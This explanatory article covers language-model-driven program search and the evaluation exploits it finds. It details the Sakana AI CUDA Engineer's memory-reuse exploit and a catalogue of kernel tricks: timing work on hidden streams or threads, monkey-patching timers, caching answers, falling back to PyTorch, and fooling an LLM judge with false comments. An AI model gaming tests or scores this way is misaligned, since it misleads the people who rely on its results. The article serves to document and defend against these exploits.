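# Evaluation exploits found by language-model-driven program search

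## What is program search with a language model, and what does its evaluator do?

Program search with a language model is a method for improving computer programs automatically. A language model proposes a program, testing code called the evaluator runs it and returns a score, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting material for the next proposals. Researchers have used the method to find new mathematical constructions, ways of multiplying matrices with fewer operations, and better scheduling rules for data centres. A run can produce thousands of programs, most of which nobody reads. The search selects programs by score, so it keeps one that scores well because of a mistake in the evaluator as readily as it keeps a good one. Several reported gains turned out to rest on such mistakes.

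Program search is older than language models. In genetic programming, an algorithm keeps a population of programs, alters them at random and uses the best to produce the next generation. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, describe program search with a language model as the same evolutionary algorithm, with the model replacing the random changes. Random changes are made without regard to what the code computes, while a model trained on large amounts of human code proposes changes that often run and sometimes help.

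### The loop

One standard test problem is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user writes a seed program, which may be crude, and an evaluator that checks the circles and returns the sum of their radii. The system then repeats five steps.

1. It draws one or more parents from the archive, the stored population of scored programs. At the start the archive holds only the seed.
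2. It puts the parents, their scores and a description of the task into a prompt, and the language model replies with a changed program, the candidate.
3. The harness, meaning the software around the evaluator, loads the candidate and runs it.
4. The evaluator turns the output into a score. Candidates that crash, run too long or return invalid output fail at this point.
5. The candidate enters the archive with its score, and may become a parent in its turn.

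*OpenEvolve* (2025), the announcement of an open-source system of that name, describes a run on this problem. The seed program put one large circle in the middle with two rings around it, for a sum of about 1.87. By generation 10 the best program used a hexagonal arrangement (2.18), and by generation 100 it used a grid (2.32). The final program replaced the placement formulas with a call to a standard numerical optimiser and reached 2.634.

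A search that generates new programs only from the current best one tends to get stuck, so most systems try to keep the archive varied. Many divide it into islands, which are subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. Another common method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best one in each cell.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and the open versions

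*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that set the pattern for this kind of search. FunSearch evolved a single short function inside a fixed skeleton that the researchers wrote. They applied it to problems including the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three possible values per coordinate, that has no three points in a line. The evolved function only gave each point a priority. The skeleton then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, so a bad function could produce a small set but not an invalid one. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, in only four of 140 runs. The experiments used on the order of a million model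 samples.

Its successor AlphaEvolve works on whole files. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and the model usually replies with edits that replace one passage with another. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines of Python | an entire file, up to hundreds of lines, any language |
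| Evaluating one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Model samples | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | state-of-the-art models help |
| Prompt | previous solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and beat it for about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method.

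A 20-line priority function inside a skeleton has few ways to interfere with its own test, but a program of several hundred lines, which may run for hours and carry out its own search, has many more. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search programs. Each program had a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, and was scored by the best object it found. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which runs exploited loopholes in the set-up.

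DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but an open version, OpenEvolve, appeared within a week of the white paper. Its example configuration has 1,000 iterations, an archive of 500 programs and five islands. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presented a system from the company Sakana AI that beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after only 150 evaluations. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces another open system, calls OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve the most prominent open-source frameworks for general algorithmic discovery. Google has since made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers, according to an announcement by Tamulevičius, a Google engineer.

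Newer designs put more work into each candidate. In Peng and colleagues' system, a persistent agent runs each island and writes its own experiments before submitting a candidate. A full run evaluates 90 candidates in addition to the seed.

### Score and merit

The score measures a program's merit, meaning what the user wants from it, such as a legal packing, faster performance on real work, or a rule that will schedule next month's jobs well. For this reason, Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, recommends treating the harness as fixed mathematics. Unlike a change to the evolving code, which alters how the search approaches a problem, a change to the harness alters the problem itself.

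Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that a better score may come from a new algorithm, retuned constants or a recombination of ideas the model already had. These are all real improvements. A score can also rise in three ways without the program getting better.

Measurement noise is the variation between scores of the same program. Timings change with temperature and with the machine's other workload, and selecting the best score magnifies the effect. If the timings of 1,000 equally fast programs have a standard deviation of 2%, the program with the best timing will look about 6.5% faster than it is. *EvoViM* (2026), on a system that evolves programs for agents in visual environments, sets a noise band using pairs of runs of the same program. The band is the larger of one scoring unit and the 95th percentile of the score differences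 within pairs.

A program overfits when it does well on the inputs tested but worse on others, even though the test itself works as intended. The usual check is a held-out test, which the search never uses. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a rule for packing items into bins on generated examples, then tested it on four standard datasets. On the smallest, it wasted 5.30% of bins, compared with 5.81% for the common "best fit" rule, and on the largest, 2.47% compared with 4.94%, so the gain was real. But when Pelleriti and colleagues took programs evolved on the public tests of programming contests and scored them on the private tests, two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

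An exploit is a candidate program's use of a flaw in the evaluator to score higher than it merits. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing the intended task. Calling it an exploit does not imply that the program intended it.

The line between overfitting and exploits is slightly blurred. A program overfits if its constants happen to suit 100 fixed test cases, but one that recognises those cases and returns stored answers is no longer doing the task, so it makes more sense to call that an exploit. Rerunning a program exposes noise, and testing it on fresh inputs exposes overfitting. An exploit can pass both checks because the fresh inputs go through the same flawed evaluator, so finding it requires a different evaluator or someone to read the code.

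### Where a score can be corrupted

Suppose the aim is to speed up a slow but trusted program, called the reference implementation. A typical evaluator generates inputs, runs the reference and stores its output. It then starts a clock, runs the candidate, stops the clock and compares the two outputs. If they agree, the score is the speedup, which is the reference's running time divided by the candidate's. Each of these steps can be exploited.

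The simplest exploit is to return the stored answer. If the answer is in memory that the candidate can reach, the candidate can pass the comparison without computing anything. The clock measures only the interval between two readings, so a candidate that postpones its work until after the second reading looks fast. A candidate that replaces the timing function can also look fast.

If every test input has the same size or structure, a shortcut that works only for that size or structure will pass, even when the evaluator has no other flaw. Bérczi worked on problems where relabelling an object should change nothing, and found that scoring a single labelling encourages programs that depend on arbitrary labels. Bérczi therefore scored each candidate on several random relabellings and kept the worst result, or something close to it.

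The environment is everything the candidate can access while it runs, including files, printed output, error messages and a simulator. Peng and colleagues hide their test instances from the agent, but a candidate has to run on those instances to get a score, so it could compute statistics about them and send these to the agent in an error message. Their system therefore withholds printed text and full error reports, and for an ordinary crash it returns only the type of error and its location. It does not isolate candidates at the operating-system level, which they list as a limitation.

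Finally, a language model may act as a judge and do some of the scoring. The judge reads the candidate program's text, including its comments. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which false comments were enough to mislead a judge.

Marking which code may change protects the evaluator's source text but may not protect the evaluator while it runs. ShinkaEvolve checks that each edit leaves the protected code unchanged and asks for a new proposal if it does not. However, a candidate that runs in the same process as the evaluator may still be able to alter the evaluator's variables and functions.

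### How a rare flaw takes over a run

If one candidate in 1,000 happens to hit a flaw, the chance that a run of N independent candidates contains at least one hit is 1 − 0.999^N. That is 63% for 1,000 candidates, 14% for ShinkaEvolve's 150, and over 99% for the 5,000 or more that Bérczi reports for a typical AlphaEvolve run. With a million samples, as in FunSearch, even a flaw that one candidate in a million hits has a 63% chance of turning up. Real candidates are not independent, because they descend from one another, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the chance of a first hit and doesn't cover later ones.

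Suppose valid programs reach a 2-fold speedup, and the flaw makes the program that exploits it appear to reach 50-fold. That program now ranks first. It would be the reported result if the run stopped here, and it becomes a parent if the run continues. Under one of ShinkaEvolve's selection rules, a program of rank r gets a weight of 1/r^α, where α sets how strongly the search favours higher-ranked programs. With α = 1 and 100 programs, the top program is chosen as a parent 19% of the time, against 1% if all had equal weight. FunSearch's rule also takes the size of the lead into account, weighting groups of equal-scoring programs by e^(s/T), where s is the score and T is a temperature setting. At T = 10, a group scoring 50 gets about 120 times the weight of a group scoring 2.

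ShinkaEvolve also has a gentler rule, which compresses the scores and penalises programs that already have many offspring. The false program can therefore have at most twice the weight of a median-scoring program with the same number of offspring. I expect this to slow the takeover more than prevent it, because each child that keeps the flaw enters the archive near the top with no offspring.

Most children are likely to keep the flaw, because an edit usually changes only a few passages of the parent. A child that loses it drops back to a 2-fold score. FunSearch's prompts show the model two parents in ascending order of score, labelled as successive versions, and ask for the next version. If only the second parent is an exploit, the obvious continuation is another exploit.

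In FunSearch, islands only slightly delay the spread of an exploit. Every four hours the system wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. An island that holds the exploit always survives, so the number of affected islands doubles on average at each reset until they fill the surviving half. With ten islands, an exploit that starts on one would typically reach all ten within a day. ShinkaEvolve bars each island's best program from migrating, which should slow the spread.

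The language model does not have to learn during the search. FunSearch used a frozen model, meaning one that was not trained further on the problems it worked on. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve the same way and contrasts it with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the problem. ThetaEvolve also trains its model, using reinforcement learning. Given the same prompt, a frozen model is as likely to write an exploit on its last call as on its first, because only the archive and the prompts drawn from it change during a run. Using a model that hits flaws a tenth as often lowers the chance of an exploit in a run of the same length, but in a run ten times as long the chance is about the same as before.

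Selection produced exploits well before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a 1997 attempt by Feldt to evolve software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The evolved controllers drove the simulated force so high that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a landing with zero force. Random variation was enough to find that bug, but it would have been much less likely to produce working code that looks up a stored answer or replaces a timer, which a language model can write in a few lines.

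## What happened with the AI CUDA Engineer?

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that later released ShinkaEvolve, presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a program search system for GPU code. The company claimed that the system made common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside programmers found that one of the fastest kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) passed the correctness test even though it skipped most of its work. Sakana had apologised by 24 February.

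### The system and its claims

Most machine-learning researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a Python library with ready-made kernels for standard operations. A specialist can sometimes make a program faster by writing a new kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates this work in four stages.

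1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes all its parameters as inputs.
2. A model translates the function into a CUDA kernel. The harness runs the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. If the kernel fails, a second model call summarises the error and the first model tries again.
3. An evolutionary search tries to make the working kernel faster, sampling 40 candidates per task. The prompt shows up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, in order from slowest to fastest.
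4. The system stores successful kernels in an "innovation archive" and retrieves the ones for similar operations as examples when it starts a new task.

The whole process cost about $15 in model fees per kernel and took less than two hours.

Sakana tested the system on KernelBench, a public benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. Each of its 250 tasks gives a reference implementation in PyTorch and asks for a faster program with the same output. Level 1 has 100 single operations, level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and level 3 has 50 whole neural networks. Lange, Prasad and colleagues reported these speedups over ordinary PyTorch:

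| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Tasks where the best kernel at least matched PyTorch | 63 | 93 | 30 | 186 |
| Median speedup on those tasks | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| Median speedup on all tasks | 1.13 | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

The paper's abstract reports 186 successes, including ties, and a median speedup of 1.52 times, which excludes the 64 tasks where the system fell short. Even without those tasks, the typical gain of 52% is far below the "10 to 100 times" that Halfacree (2025) reported from the launch in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. That range described the best few results, including a 57-fold speedup for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and a 112-fold speedup for a three-step operation that begins with a 3D convolution.

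The company also published an archive of about 30,600 kernels, of which about 17,500 had passed the correctness check. On the archive's website, Lange, Prasad and colleagues advertised speedups of up to 381-fold for instance normalisation, which rescales each example's values to a standard mean and spread. They also advertised up to 147-fold for multiplying two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. Their paper gives about 4-fold for instance normalisation and 4.5-fold for the matrix multiplication. One possible reason for the gap is that the team checked its top kernels by hand for the paper but not for the website.

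### The outside checks

Users on X reran a published kernel that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster than PyTorch, and found it about three times slower. This was probably the lower triangular kernel, for which the website gave a figure of 147. One user, @main_horse, also ran the kernel and the PyTorch reference in both orders, and the kernel passed the correctness check only when the reference ran first.

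A correct kernel should pass in either order, because the two programs are supposed to be independent. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in the kernel's code and agreed that the true result was a threefold slowdown. He added that Sakana should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

### How an unfinished kernel passed

The flaw involves how PyTorch manages GPU memory. When a program no longer needs a tensor, PyTorch's name for an array of numbers, PyTorch marks its block of memory as free but doesn't erase the contents. It keeps the block for the next tensor of similar size, because requesting new memory from the GPU's driver is slow. A program can then reserve the block with the function torch.empty, without clearing it.

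For the lower triangular task, a pass could happen as follows.

1. The harness creates two lower triangular matrices and runs the reference, which multiplies them. The product goes into a block of memory, block 1.
2. The reference then clears everything above the diagonal and writes the result into a second block. The product of two lower triangular matrices is already lower triangular, so there is nothing to clear and the two blocks hold the same numbers.
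3. The reference returns the tensor in block 2, and the harness keeps it for the comparison. Nothing needs the tensor in block 1 any more, so PyTorch marks that block as free.
4. The harness runs the candidate, which reserves memory for its output with torch.empty. The output is the same size as the product, so PyTorch will usually hand over block 1, with the right answer still in it.
5. The candidate computes part of the output, or none of it, and returns the block.
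6. The harness compares block 1 with block 2 and finds that they match.

For example, suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), and the second has rows (4, 0) and (5, 6). Their product has rows (4, 0) and (23, 18). If the reference runs first, a faulty kernel that computes only the first row writes (4, 0) and leaves the reference's (23, 18) in memory, so the output is correct. If the faulty kernel runs first, its second row contains whatever an earlier program left in memory, perhaps zeros, and the comparison fails. This is why reversing the order exposed the problem.

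The freed tensor can be the reference's output itself, not only an intermediate product. If a harness copies that output elsewhere and discards the original, the answer is left in free memory on every task.

Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in issue 401 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that the system had in effect marked its own homework without testing anything. The test did run, but it compared the reference's answer with a leftover copy of the same answer. Fresh random inputs would not have helped, since the reference would have computed the new answer just before the candidate ran.

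A kernel can benefit from this flaw through ordinary code and a common bug, so the exploit doesn't require a model that set out to cheat. Reserving the output with torch.empty is standard practice, even in correct kernels. A CUDA program divides its output among thousands of threads, and if it starts too few, part of the output never gets written. The correctness check would normally reject such a kernel, but the flaw lets it pass. The less the kernel computes, the faster it runs and the higher it scores, so the search builds new candidates from it.

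### Where the flaw came from

The flaw that Sakana's search found was very likely already in the KernelBench code that Sakana had built on. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later post by the benchmark's creators at Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists kernels that do nothing and reuse the reference's memory among the common exploits they have seen.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already found the same exploit in a different search system. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published on 14 February, six days before Sakana's launch, describes running that system on a modified version of KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana also used. The system made 300 attempts per task with most models. METR's researchers inspected the solutions by hand and removed one that was far too fast. They believed that torch.empty had reallocated the memory used by the reference,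 which gave the kernel its answer "for free".

Lange, Prasad and colleagues at Sakana cite METR's work in their limitations section, where they explain that they kept all the KernelBench tasks to allow a simple comparison with earlier results. They also say they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial or exploitative code. As explained above, a range of inputs would not expose memory reuse if the reference always ran first. Someone reading the code might have noticed that a kernel started too few threads, but that is easy to miss.

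### Faulty tasks

METR objected mainly to KernelBench's tasks. Its researchers removed 45 of the 250 (the Stanford team puts the number at 43, and Sakana at about 40) because a kernel could pass them without doing the intended computation, or because they were unrealistically easy to speed up. These flaws are unrelated to memory reuse, so a task with a constant answer remains faulty even if the harness handles memory carefully.

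Some tasks had outputs that all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. KernelBench accepts any output within 0.01 of the reference, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes these tasks. In other tasks, the output hardly changed when the random inputs changed, so a kernel could store one answer and return it every time. METR's example is the mean of a softmax, which is always 1/n because softmax turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. In a third group, the outputs were nearly uniform along one dimension of the tensor, which made it unrealistically easy to reduce the computation.

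METR also objected to tasks in which recurrent neural networks kept their internal state between calls, and rewrote those tasks to take the state as an input. It fixed some other tasks by varying the network's weights or the spread of the inputs, and warned that more faulty tasks probably remained.

One of Sakana's most impressive results, a 112-fold speedup, was on a task of this kind. The task applies a 3D convolution, then group normalisation, then a mean. Group normalisation shifts each group of values so its average is zero, then applies a scale and an offset to each channel. When the scales are equal, as they are at the start of training, the mean over all channels and positions depends only on the offsets. A kernel could therefore skip the convolution, which is nearly all of the work, and still return the right number.

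### Sakana's correction

Sakana's first response was quick. In a statement that Halfacree added to his article on 24 February, the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that "in a number of cases" let it avoid the correctness check. It also admitted to other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologised to its readers and promised to revise the paper and its results. It had already changed the harness to close many of the loopholes. Halfacree's original article mentions that Sakana had discarded some early results because they reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, so it had encountered at least one form of the problem before it apologised.

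Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* reports that Ha told Nikkei Asia the system had "cheated" and that, based on preliminary results, the real improvement would be closer to 10% to 100%. That is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, compared with the 10 to 100 times claimed at launch.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller account in September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which presented a new version of the system. They ran it on the 200 tasks of levels 1 and 2 and compared it with Kevin-32B, a model that the company Cognition had trained to write kernels. Their system easily outperformed Kevin-32B, with an average speedup of 3.13, but they found that most of the gain came from faulty tasks. Without those tasks, the average speedup was 1.49.

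They used four measurements modelled on METR's filters to find the faulty tasks: whether outputs were very small, whether they varied across random seeds, whether they were uniform along a dimension, and whether they depended on the input. They also asked a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to identify tasks whose reference implementation was inefficient or did redundant work. They excluded 88 of the 200 tasks, 19 from level 1 and 69 from level 2. The excluded tasks include those for all four level 2 kernels in the February paper's table of highlights, and for two of the four level 1 kernels.

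They print the code of two kernels that they call cheating, and the two work quite differently.

The first kernel, with a speedup of 124, is for a level 2 task. The reference applies a transposed 3D convolution, averages the result over its channels, adds a constant, applies softmax and then tanh, and multiplies by a scaling factor. The averaging leaves only one channel, and the softmax of a single number is always 1, so every entry of the output is tanh(1), about 0.76, times the scaling factor. The kernel contains long loops that compute the convolution and the average, but it never uses the result. It writes that fixed value instead, next to a code comment that softmax on a single value always gives 1. Compilers normally delete calculations whose results are never used, which probably accounts for most of the speed.

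The second, with a speedup of 51, multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only scales each row by one number. For an N × N diagonal matrix and an N × M matrix, the kernel does the N × M multiplications this takes. The reference treats the diagonal matrix as a full one and does N² × M, nearly all of them by zero. This was also a highlight of the February launch, where the first translated kernel was 40 times faster than PyTorch before any evolutionary search. The kernel is correct for any diagonal matrix, and "cheating" seems too strong a word for it. A PyTorch user could get most of this gain by rewriting one line of the reference.

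The three faults need different repairs:

| Fault | Example | Is the kernel right on new inputs? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover answer in memory | Lower triangular matrices | No | Change the harness |
| Constant output | Softmax of one number | Yes, but it skips the intended work | Change the task |
| Slow reference | Diagonal matrix | Yes | Compare with a better reference |

A few huge values could account for much of the fall from 3.13 to 1.49, because both figures are averages. If 3.13 is a plain mean over 200 tasks, the two kernels above contribute almost 0.9 of it between them. The February paper mostly reported medians, which a few false results would hardly move, so the September figures don't imply that its median of 1.52 was double what it should have been. The September figures also come from a newer system with different language models, and Sakana had reworked its harness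 by then, so memory reuse probably had little to do with the fall. Faulty tasks alone were enough to double the average.

The average also depends on which tasks are excluded. Only 26 of the 88 excluded tasks failed one of the four measurements. The other 62 were excluded only because Claude judged the reference inefficient or redundant. Sometimes it was clearly right, as with the diagonal matrix, but it also flagged a task that applies a convolution and then the same smooth function, Mish, twice. Applying Mish twice gives a different result from applying it once, and a kernel that does both in a single pass through memory saves time in a way that would also be useful elsewhere. When Scaling Intelligence Lab revised KernelBench, it kept tasks with unusual or redundant operations if they resembled real use, and replaced a task only when it could find no way to repair it. Under that more lenient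 standard, the average after exclusions could differ somewhat from 1.49, though the 124-fold result would still be excluded, because the revised benchmark fixes tasks in which a softmax after a mean produces only ones.

### What held up, and what was never revised

The smaller gains are much more credible than the large ones. The 1.49 average lies within Ha's range. On its filtered tasks and some new ones, METR had found an average speedup of 1.81 with OpenAI's o3-mini and 2.01 when it took the best result from any model. METR counted a task as 1 if every attempt was slower than the reference, which raises the average a little. Its researchers pointed out that KernelBench's references are simple PyTorch code, not the tuned kernels that large AI companies use.

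The February results show how much the choice of comparison matters, even for a valid kernel. One of the highlights was a kernel for layer normalisation, a task that is not on the September list of faulty ones. It ran 7.8 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but only 0.69 times as fast as torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that optimises code automatically. Anyone already using torch.compile would have lost time by switching to the new kernel.

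Sakana's claim that the system could translate most PyTorch code into working CUDA also held up fairly well. The original figure, over 91% of the 250 tasks, relied on the flawed correctness check, so it may include some unfinished kernels. In September Lange, Sun and colleagues reported 95% for levels 1 and 2, with a much stricter tolerance of 0.00001. They also built a new set of tasks with a more demanding harness, and their best kernels on it were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed on input sizes that the search had not used, while those for a block of a ResNet image network kept their advantage.

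The record for level 3 is less clear because the September list of faulty tasks covers only levels 1 and 2. A 1.44-fold speedup for ResNet18, a widely used image network, looks plausible because it is modest and came mostly from combining two operations so that the data passed through memory once instead of twice. The largest level 3 speedup in the table of highlights, 7-fold, was for a simple recurrent network. METR had criticised KernelBench's recurrent networks for carrying state between calls, and the Stanford team later rewrote them all, so the 7-fold figure needs retesting.

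Sakana never fully carried out the promised revision of the original paper. The version on its website is still dated 20 February 2025, and the abstract still gives 186 successes, a median of 1.52 and speedups of 50-fold or more. Lange, Prasad and colleagues did add a paragraph to the limitations section on page 22. In it, they thank @main_horse for helping to identify the memory exploit and describe it as affecting "a small percentage of cases", but they do not list the cases or recalculate the results.

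The September paper, Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, is a separate work about a newer system. By August 2026, the web address of the launch announcement showed only this paper's title and abstract, with no mention of the original claims. The kernel archive's website went uncorrected for longer. In November 2025, nine months after the apology, it still described the archive as verified and advertised the 381-fold and 147-fold speedups. It also recommended the kernels as training data for other language models, and outside researchers who wanted to use them had to do their own filtering.

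## How do generated GPU programs beat their tests, and which checks stop them?

The memory reuse that produced the AI CUDA Engineer's false results is easy to prevent. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) prevented it by running the candidate before the reference, so that the reference's answer was not yet in memory. Kernels have passed their tests in many other ways, including doing work that the timer doesn't measure, returning a stored answer, and calling the PyTorch function they were meant to replace. Most of these exploits now have a countermeasure, but several countermeasures also reject legitimate programs.

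Some of the kernels described here came from evolutionary search. Others came from coding agents, which write, run and revise code over many steps, or from reinforcement learning, which uses the score to train the model. The evaluators for all three methods work in much the same way, so they share the same flaws.

### Hiding work from the clock

A CPU program starts a kernel by adding it to a queue on the GPU, called a stream, and then continues without waiting for the result. The GPU works through each stream in order but can run several streams at the same time. PyTorch puts all GPU work in one default stream unless the program creates others. A typical harness times a candidate by adding a time marker to the default stream before and after calling it, then calculating the difference.

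If the candidate runs its real kernel on a stream it creates, the default stream stays almost empty. The two timing markers on the default stream end up next to each other, so the measured time is little more than the time needed to launch the work. The other stream has usually finished by the time the harness compares outputs, so the answer is correct even though the measured time is wrong. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), a study that sets an attacking agent against a benchmark's defences, cites 82 cases in 250 runs of CUDA-L1, a reinforcement learning system.

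The obvious fix is to make the harness wait for every stream before it stops the clock. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) do this in *SOL-ExecBench*, an Nvidia benchmark of 235 kernel tasks, and also ban extra streams. Their kernels came from groups of agents working in rounds. Each round could build on the valid solutions of the one before, so the process resembled evolutionary search. The ban also rules out a legitimate use of separate streams, which is to run independent pieces of work at the same time. Lin and colleagues concede that a submission may therefore be unable to reproduce their own baseline, which relies on torch.compile, but they accept this because the large kernels in language models gain little from extra streams. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agent-written kernels on Ascend accelerators, also restricts submissions with several streams until its software can observe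 the streams reliably.

A candidate can start a background thread in Python, return at once, and let the thread launch the kernel after the clock has stopped. Waiting for the GPU to finish doesn't prevent this, because the work hasn't reached the GPU yet. Lin and colleagues' harness therefore counts the active threads.

One reported exploit could have arisen by accident. A CUDA graph records a series of GPU operations so that a program can replay them with little overhead. PyTorch records the graph on a separate stream, and in one submission the code failed to pass that stream to a kernel written with a different Nvidia tool. The kernel ran once, during the recording, and filled the output with the right numbers, but the recording stayed empty, so every timed replay did nothing and took almost no time.

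A candidate can also tamper with the clock. Python lets a running program replace a function in another module, which is called monkey patching. A candidate running in the same process as the clock can replace PyTorch's elapsed_time, which computes the time between two markers, with a function that returns a tiny number. Lin and colleagues record the memory addresses of the critical functions before the candidate runs and compare them afterwards. A replacement that restores the original function after its last call could still go undetected, so keeping the clock in a separate process is safer.

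These tricks are easier to find when the evaluator's code is visible. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe open GPU competitions for people and coding agents, with public evaluation code. Timer manipulation and physically impossible scores both got past the verifier. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents that could see all of the project's code reported speedups above 1,000 in early runs on one task, without actually improving the kernel.

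### Returning a stored answer

A single timing is noisy, so a harness runs each candidate many times. Lin and colleagues use 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, and repeat the set three times. A candidate can exploit this repetition by computing the answer once, storing it, and returning the stored copy on every later run.

*The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* is a competitor's account of a contest entry that returned cached output instead of running its solver during the timed interval. The contest, run by the GPU MODE community, asked for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of batches of symmetric matrices. The entry briefly led with a time of 1.203 milliseconds. The author's fastest version without a cache took 29.932 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. After the cached entry was removed, the author's accepted submission ranked 27th.

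To reuse a stored answer, a candidate program has to match the current input to an earlier one, most easily by its memory address. Lin and colleagues therefore copy the inputs before every run and shift their addresses by 256 bytes each time. But the copies have the same values, so a candidate that stores its answer by the input's shape or first few numbers would still find the right answer. A language model checks the source code for this kind of caching. Changing the values before every timed run and checking some of the outputs would be a more direct test, but it would slow each evaluation.

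Two exploits take advantage of the order in which the harness checks and times a candidate. In one, the candidate does the full computation until it has passed the correctness check, then skips the computation. The countermeasure is to repeat the correctness check with new random inputs. In the other, the candidate returns an object that looks like a tensor but computes its values only when the harness compares it with the reference, which happens after timing has ended. Lin and colleagues accept only genuine PyTorch tensors, and *CANN Bench* requires the output to exist in full before it accepts a result.

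### Leaving the work to PyTorch

The easiest way to pass a KernelBench task is to copy the PyTorch reference, which gives a correct answer with a speedup of 1. Baronio and colleagues, who trained a model by reinforcement learning, often saw this in early experiments with a small model. Sometimes the model copied the reference outright, and sometimes it wrapped a faulty kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. It also defined a class that inherited the reference's methods.

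With reinforcement learning, copying can come to dominate the model's output as well as the archive. If a model can't yet write a working kernel, only the copies earn a reward, so training makes them more likely. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model, but on tasks that combined several operations, it wrote kernels only for the simple ones, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and left the computationally heavy convolution to PyTorch.

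One remedy was to give zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's neural-network functions or contained the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass". This check is easy to run and hard to get around, but it also rejects correct kernels that contain a harmless error handler.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, also used reinforcement learning and found six ways a program can appear to use a custom kernel. Their first defence, reachability analysis, starts at the program's entry point, follows every name the code mentions, and fails the program if it never reaches a custom kernel. The last column below follows from how this analysis works.

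| Exploit | What the program does | Does reachability analysis catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the standard PyTorch operation | Yes, if there is no other kernel |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Yes |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Probably not, since the code still mentions it |
| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch, then copies the result with a custom kernel | No |
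| No-op kernel | Uses a custom kernel to add zeros or multiply by ones | No |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and discards the result | No |

GPT-5 then judges the programs that pass. Its prompt lists the known exploits and includes an "unknown" category for new ones. The model in training is also a version of GPT-5, so the judge may share some of its blind spots.

Whether a library call is an exploit depends on what the user asked for. Lin and colleagues accept programs that use Nvidia's cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries, because they want to know how close a program can get to the hardware's limits. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), which compares ways of organising coding agents, includes a task that forbids prebuilt kernel libraries.

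### Tasks with little to compute

Some kernels skip work and still produce the correct output. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* lists several KernelBench steps that have no effect, such as taking the maximum over a dimension of size 1, limiting values that are already within the limits, or applying dropout, which sets random values to zero only during training. A kernel that leaves out such a step gives the same output as the reference on every input of that shape, so no test of the output can catch it.

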